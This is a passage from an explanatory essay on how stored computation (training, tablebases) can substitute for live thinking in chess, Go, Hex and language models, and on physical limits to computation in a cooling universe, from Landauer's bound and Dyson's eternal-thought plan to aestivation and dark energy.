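Other problems grow in the same way. A question with 100 yes-or-no details has about 10^30 versions, so nobody can store an answer to each. It is more practical to prepare for the likely ones. Lichess' *Op1* describes the partial eight-piece set in the table, which covers positions where a white and a black pawn block each other's path. These are 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. One occurred in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, a game Garry Kasparov lost to Anatoly Karpov. Analysts took about 30 years to establish that a single bishop move would have saved the game, and the eight-piece set now gives that move instantly.

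However, perfect answers do not always help much. In a test of 50,000 games in the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion*, tables for up to six pieces made the chess program Stockfish about one Elo point stronger, which is within the margin of error. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) Stockfish presumably already plays most of these endings well without the tables. But in draughts, the program Chinook came across stored positions much more often as it looked ahead, and the University of Alberta's *Endgame Databases* credits a table of 444 billion positions with a pivotal role in Chinook's success.

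### Practice as stored computation

Training a neural network stores answers that are less exact but cover far more questions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion moves in positions from ten million human games. At 50 milliseconds each, this would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

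The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon leaves the training data. But it didn't learn all of Stockfish's skill. In a tournament between programs, the network had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per possible move as before, had 2711. With that gap, the network would score about 9 per cent of the points against Stockfish.

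AlphaGo Zero repeated this kind of compression many times. In each position, its network picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search then used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually found a better move than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, then used the improved network to guide the next search.

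After 40 days and 29 million games, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, its network was rated 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version that searched. But practice had made the network alone nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program rated 3,144. AlphaGo Fan had combined its own judgement with search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015.

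Human practice probably works in a similar way. When the chess champion Max Euwe understood a position in five seconds, he was drawing on many years of slower study.

### How much thinking can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the AI researcher Andy Jones measured how much search can be replaced by extra training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards of different sizes. On the largest, with nine cells along each side, he varied the search before each move from one position to 512. Ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search. A player that searches 512 positions would need about 200 times as much training to play equally well while searching only one, and search can't be reduced any further.

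Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. He had expected search to take much less compute, because thinking during a game only has to improve one move, while training has to improve moves in every position that might come up.

The exchange rate also tells us how to divide a fixed amount of work. Let *T* be the computation spent on training, *q* the computation per move and *N* the number of moves. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, a player of constant strength needs

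*q* = *c* ÷ *T*^1.18,

where *c* depends on how strong the player is. The total cost, *T* + *Nq*, is smallest when its derivative, 1 − 1.18 *Nq*/*T*, is zero, so *T* should be 1.18 *Nq*. A Hex player should therefore spend about 54 per cent of its computation on training and the rest on all its moves together. The more moves it expects to make, the more training it should do. This only holds within the range that Jones measured, so it doesn't tell somebody with a single question to spend half their life preparing for it.

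Language models seem to allow a similar exchange, though the rate is less certain. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) concludes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model with a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it answers. But his example doesn't support that figure. To score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by models trained with 10^25. The difference in computation is probably smaller still, because models with less training are usually smaller and use less computation per token.

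Longer answers can't replace training indefinitely either. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. How well longer answers make up for less training also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about nine times as much training computation as gpt-oss-20b. It gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer service.

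*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted formulas to the results of 106 small models. It found that if a model will make many attempts at each problem, developers should make it much smaller than usual and train it on much more text. One attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much computation as 100 attempts by one with 700 million. Small models trained this way did better in the paper's tests, but the tests covered only eight simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. The paper also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect evaluator. The mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that extra attempts are a better use of computation than extra training only when the evaluator is good and the task is easy enough.

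### The slow company

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a thought experiment to apply the same question to a whole organisation. To work out how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it, they ask how much a company would achieve with far less time and fewer, less able staff. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

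| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | a normal mixture | as good as the world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total work, in person-years | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |

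AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step in the other direction, so he expects it to speed up progress at least 10 times, and his best guess is 20 times.

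To defend the symmetry, he imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than us and whose researchers are no better than our median. A normal human company would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. He argues that we should expect about as much from the next step up as the aliens would from a step up to our level, unless we have a specific reason to think that returns to faster thinking run out at human speed.

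The comparison isolates the effect of extra thinking by giving every company the same total amount of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore that a company with 50 years could run a five-year experiment. They also assume that AutomatedCorp's AI researchers have ideas as varied as people's, and that the company can already train small, capable models with little computing, so it can run many useful experiments. They allow for the difficulty of coordinating large teams by treating a fiftyfold increase in staff as worth no more than a fivefold one.

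The most important objection is that experiments may limit progress however fast the researchers think. In the same way, a farmer with a hundred times the usual water will hardly grow more wheat on the same land, though one with a hundredth of it will grow much less. Greenblatt answered that computing for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, with no sign that progress depends on a narrow balance between computing and staff. One commenter replied that the bottleneck might be the number of experiments on models close in size to the best current ones, a number that had not grown in the same way. Experiments on a model as weak as GPT-2 might never have led anyone to reasoning models. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run more experiments near that size.

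Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would hardly know what to do with them. AI companies have developed their methods around a very different balance of chips and researchers, and their normal training runs take longer than a week. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would do better than one suddenly placed in them, so the thought experiment may exaggerate the harm of slowness and, by symmetry, the benefit of speed. Greenblatt accepts that people need time to get started, which makes cutting a year to a week more restrictive than cutting 50 years to one.

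A third commenter separated thinking time from calendar time by imagining that SlowCorp's staff worked one four-hour session a year for 50 years, while 200,000 chips ran continuously. The staff would work about as many hours as in a non-stop week, with the same total computing, but they could start each session with the results of a year-long experiment. The commenter expected this version to achieve much more. If that is right, a slow mind has an advantage over a fast one with the same number of thoughts, because it can learn from the world between thoughts.

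A simple calculation shows how much depends on waiting. Suppose a share *w* of a company's year consists of waiting that no researcher can shorten, and the rest goes 50 times as fast. The overall speedup is

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/50).

For the speedup to reach 20, *w* can be at most about 3 per cent, or 11 days a year. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, who might find ways to avoid some of the waiting. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to expect much more thinking to speed up research, but weak evidence for any particular number.

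### Why minds use both

Speed matters most when something outside the thinker sets the pace, such as a falling aircraft, a rival or the weather. A slow mind can make up for its speed by thinking longer when the question stays the same and a late answer is still useful. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1637 to 1994, but the problem didn't change and they lost only time. Extra speed may also add little when a thinker has to wait for experiments.

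Most practical problems are only partly foreseeable, so it helps to work slowly in advance on whatever will come up often and save live thinking for what is particular to the case. Some AI researchers now build this division into their models. The method in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) does extra computation in periodic offline phases, so the model learns more from its context without taking longer to produce each token.

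Sullenberger had no time to learn to fly an aircraft without engine power, but he had flown for almost 20,000 hours and only had to decide where to land. The airline's checklist for losing both engines was less useful. It was written for high altitude, and the crew ran out of time before they could finish it. Investigators then spent more than a year studying the flight, which had lasted about five minutes, and recommended a checklist for losing both engines near the ground.

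## How much computation could a slow mind get from a cooling universe?

A slow mind normally takes longer than a fast one to do the same work, but with the same limited supply of energy it may be able to take more steps in total, because a step can use less energy when a machine takes it slowly or in colder surroundings. The universe cools as it expands, so physicists have asked how much thought a patient civilisation could get from a fixed store of energy, and whether it would ever have to stop thinking.

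### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost. To erase one bit in surroundings at temperature *T*, a machine has to give off at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules of heat. Here *T* is in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 3 K, roughly the present temperature of the background radiation that fills space, it is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules, so the same energy can erase 100 times as many bits.

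*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the limit from the laws that total entropy never falls and that energy is conserved. A random bit has two possible states, which gives it an entropy, or disorder, of *k* ln 2. Erasing the bit removes this entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, and the machine has to supply this energy.

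The limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do most of its work without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate loses information. It outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step. It can save its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards until its memory is blank again. In principle, it needs energy only to prepare the input, record the answer and correct errors.

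In practice, a reversible computer also loses energy to something like friction, but it loses less when it runs slowly. Bennett and colleagues note that in the most realistic models, each step produces entropy in inverse proportion to the time it takes. A machine that spends ten times as long on each step can therefore complete ten times as many steps before it runs out of energy, though completing them all takes 100 times as long.

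Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because errors build up with time. If a step lasts *τ* seconds, the machine loses energy *c*/*τ* to friction and uses *eτ* to correct errors, where *c* and *e* are constants that depend on the machine. The total is smallest when *τ* = √(*c*/*e*). With longer steps, the extra energy needed to correct errors is greater than the energy saved on friction.

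### Dyson's plan for thinking for ever

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether a finite store of energy could support an unlimited amount of thought. He assumed that a mind could move into a body suited to the cold. He proposed that if every energy in that body and the temperature of its surroundings were halved, the mind would have the same experiences at half the speed. Subjective time, his term for the amount of experience a mind has had, would therefore build up at a rate proportional to temperature.

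Each thought then also costs half as much energy. With half as many thoughts per second, the mind uses a quarter of the power. Over a long period,

subjective time ∝ ∫ *T* d*t*, and energy used ∝ ∫ *T*² d*t*.

A mind with a fixed number of electrons can't keep cooling forever, because it has to get rid of its waste heat. If it could keep lowering its temperature *T* as 1/*t*, its subjective time would grow without limit, as the logarithm of *t*, while its total energy use stayed finite. But Dyson showed that the power it can radiate falls at least as fast as *T*³, while the heat it produces falls only as *T*². Below some temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as there are in living things on Earth, he put this temperature at about 10^−21 K. A mind that stayed at that temperature would use energy at a constant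 rate and eventually run out.

Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking for only a fraction *g* of the time but radiating heat all the time. In his example, *g* and the mind's temperature *T* both fall as *t*^(−3/8). Subjective time then builds up at a rate proportional to *gT*, or *t*^(−3/4), so its total grows without limit, as *t*^(1/4). Power use is proportional to *gT*², or *t*^(−9/8), which falls fast enough to keep the total energy finite.

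The table applies these formulas to a mind that is always awake today, at 300 K, in a universe 13.8 billion years old.

| Age of the universe | Temperature of the mind | Share of time awake | Subjective years from today | Share of all its energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times today's | 9.5 K | 3% | 500 billion | 68% |
| 100 million times today's | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 5.5 trillion | 90% |
| 10^16 times today's | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 550 trillion | 99% |

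Each row takes far longer to reach than the one before, but the mind always reaches it. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules to continue for ever, the amount the Sun radiates in a few hours.

The plan depends on several assumptions:

- The laws of physics don't change, and we already know the relevant ones.
- Protons never decay, so matter lasts.
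- The universe expands for ever, and its temperature can fall as low as the mind needs.
- Thought depends on the structure of a brain and not on what it is made of.
- The link between temperature and speed holds however cold the mind gets. Dyson said that no experiment could test this.
- The mind's memory can keep growing.

Under the finite-state bound, a mind with a fixed number of bits would eventually repeat itself, so to avoid this it would need a growing memory. Dyson accepted that the number of available atoms limits any digital memory. He suggested storing information in a continuous quantity instead, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, a civilisation could measure the angle to more and more digits, so the memory's capacity would grow as the logarithm of time.

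If such a memory gains one bit whenever the age of the universe doubles, its number of states grows in proportion to *t*. Subjective time grows only as *t*^(1/4), so the mind would never have to repeat itself. But it could store very little new knowledge, since one angle would have gained only 53 bits by the last row of the table.

### A universe that stops cooling

In 1998, two teams of astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unexplained property of empty space. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that Dyson's plan fails if dark energy stays constant. Every observer in such a universe has a horizon from beyond which nothing can reach them, and the horizon gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature, about 2.7 × 10^−30 K. A mind could get colder than this only by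 using energy for refrigeration. Each thought would therefore require some minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

Dyson seems to have accepted this. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites him as writing in 2004 that his plan fails if the acceleration continues.

The accelerating expansion of the universe would also deprive a patient mind of data. Krauss and Starkman estimated that in about 150 billion years, the expansion will stretch the wavelength of light from beyond our local group of galaxy clusters more than 5,000-fold, and that after a little over two trillion years, nobody here could detect that light. A mind that put off studying distant galaxies until then would have to rely on old records.

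Krauss and Starkman argued that thought would have to end even without this minimum temperature:

- A civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy, because the expansion spreads matter and radiation out faster than any machine can collect them.
- A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually fail. Nobody would be awake to repair it.
- A cold enough object can no longer exchange heat with its surroundings. The particles in it can occupy only certain energy levels, and at very low temperatures there isn't enough heat to move them from one level to the next.
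- A finite number of particles can hold only a finite memory. A mind that keeps observing or starting new calculations must erase old information, and each erasure costs energy. A reversible computer might avoid the cost by never erasing anything, but it could then perform only a finite number of different computations.

*Is Life Analog or Digital?* (Dyson, 2001) replied that these arguments are right about digital life but wrong about analogue life, which would process information in continuous quantities. Its example was an intelligent dust cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. As the cloud cools, it can expand, which brings its energy levels closer together and gives each grain more possible states, so the cloud never freezes into a single state and its memory can grow without any new matter.

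This is a good answer to the arguments about energy levels and fixed memory, at least in principle. Nobody knows how to build such a mind, or whether it could keep its continuous quantities precise enough to be useful. The answer also doesn't help if dark energy is constant, because an analogue mind would face the same minimum temperature. Even under their limit, Krauss and Starkman thought that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle continue for more than 10^50 years, if matter itself lasts that long.

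### Waiting for a colder sky

Even if thought must end eventually, a civilisation can try to think as much as possible before then. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that it should wait for the universe to cool. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it as a reason why we see no aliens. The background radiation is now about 10^30 times warmer than the minimum it will reach in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits. The mass of the Earth could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

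But a civilisation's own waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky, so it gets the full gain only if it works almost inconceivably slowly. Sandberg and colleagues considered a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, 100 megaparsecs across, that turns all its ordinary matter into energy. The next table shows the effect of using that energy at three different rates. (They give 10^80 erasures for the fastest, but their own figures for energy and temperature imply 10^90.)

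| Working temperature | Time taken | Bits erased | Gain over working at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^−6 K | 10^33 years | 10^90 | 400,000 times |
| 10^−8 K | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | 300 million times |
| about 10^−30 K | about 10^132 years | 10^115 | about 10^30 times |

In the last case, the civilisation would have to wait about 10^17 years after each erasure for the heat to escape. If protons decay after about 10^34 years, only the first case is possible, and the gain falls from 10^30 to 400,000. When its own heat sets its temperature, a civilisation has to spread its work over 10,000 times as long to get ten times as many erasures.

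Most of this computation would also be parallel. A message would take 326 million years to cross the civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that if every step needed the latest results from the whole civilisation, it could take only about 10^25 consecutive steps in 10^34 years. A smaller group could take many more consecutive steps, but would work alone most of the time.

Waiting has risks too. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant argued that civilisations that use matter and energy early would multiply and displace those that sleep. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed a sleeping civilisation could defend its territory, but admitted that this was hard to judge.

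### Why a civilisation could start now

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argued that Sandberg and colleagues had wrongly assumed that a computer must release its waste entropy into the background radiation. A computer can instead put the entropy into ordinary matter, because almost everything around us is more ordered than it could be. They measure this spare order, called negentropy, in bits. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

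Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An ideal engine between them can use the flow of heat to erase bits and put the waste entropy into the colder object. It can continue until both are at the same temperature. If the two objects start with entropy *S* and could hold at most *S*_max, the number of bits the engine can erase is

(*S*_max − *S*) ÷ (*k* ln 2).

The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so waiting brings no benefit. Starting early also leaves the energy available for later, because the objects still contain all of it as heat. A civilisation that insulates them well can use that heat when the sky is colder.

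Waiting pays only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to the same temperature. Then it has to exploit the difference between its warm matter and the cold sky. If the matter has a constant heat capacity *C* and is *r* times as warm as the sky, the civilisation can erase

(*C* ÷ (*k* ln 2)) × (*r* − 1 − ln *r*)

bits. For matter at 300 K, the last bracket is about 94 under a sky at 3 K and about 100,000 under a sky at 0.003 K, so waiting for the colder sky allows over 1,000 times as many erasures. A civilisation that started at 3 K and kept its matter as cold as the sky from then on would gain almost nothing more, because the temperature difference would never be large again.

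The objection is convincing as long as a civilisation still has stars, planets and gas that are far from equilibrium. It doesn't refute the idea that a colder universe allows more computation, because as the sky cools, the number of late erasures in this formula still grows almost in inverse proportion to its temperature. Bennett and colleagues doubt that the advantage would remain in a realistic model, in which insulation is imperfect and heat takes longer and longer to escape. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

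Hanson concludes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that a civilisation should start its computers as soon as possible, though it might want to run them slowly because slower steps waste less negentropy. On this view, thinking slowly for a long time uses resources better than sleeping first.

### Is dark energy weakening?

The minimum temperature of 2.7 × 10^−30 K depends on dark energy staying constant, which cosmologists now have some reason to doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. Schilling (2026) reports in *Dark energy could be fading* that DESI's first three years of data suggest the expansion is still accelerating, but that the acceleration is getting weaker. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is convinced, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou is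 confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

Other results from 2026 support some departure from the standard theory. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) describes a supernova catalogue that adds to the evidence, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit the theory either. But *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) says the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which set of supernovas researchers use. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) says measurements of the expansion alone cannot show whether dark energy is changing or our theory of gravity is wrong.

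In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that the expansion is no longer accelerating, but this claim has held up less well. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls it a false alarm, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) also reports that the acceleration continues. DESI has since finished a map of nearly 47 million galaxies and quasars, according to *An Interplay Between Fractional Calculus and Holographic Dark Energy* (2026), which should allow more precise tests.

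If dark energy faded and the universe kept expanding, the minimum temperature could fall towards zero. This would remove the clearest objection to Dyson's plan, but the problems with collecting energy, alarm clocks and memory would remain. If the universe eventually collapsed instead, it would heat up, and Dyson calculated that no mind following his scaling law could fit unlimited subjective time into the years before the end. Deutsch has described a more hopeful possibility, the omega-point theory, in which a collapsing universe provides unlimited energy, memory and computing steps before it ends. We can't tell from present evidence which of these futures to expect.

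### What 10^30 times more steps would add

Even the most optimistic of these calculations gives a limit only on how many steps a mind could take, not on how much insight it would gain from them. Returns to search usually diminish. With 10^30 times more steps, a chess player who examined every line of play could look only about 19 moves further ahead. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, the lemma cut the search by a factor of nearly 10^15. Two discoveries that useful would reduce the work by about the same factor as a mind could gain in computation by waiting more than a trillion years for the sky to cool.
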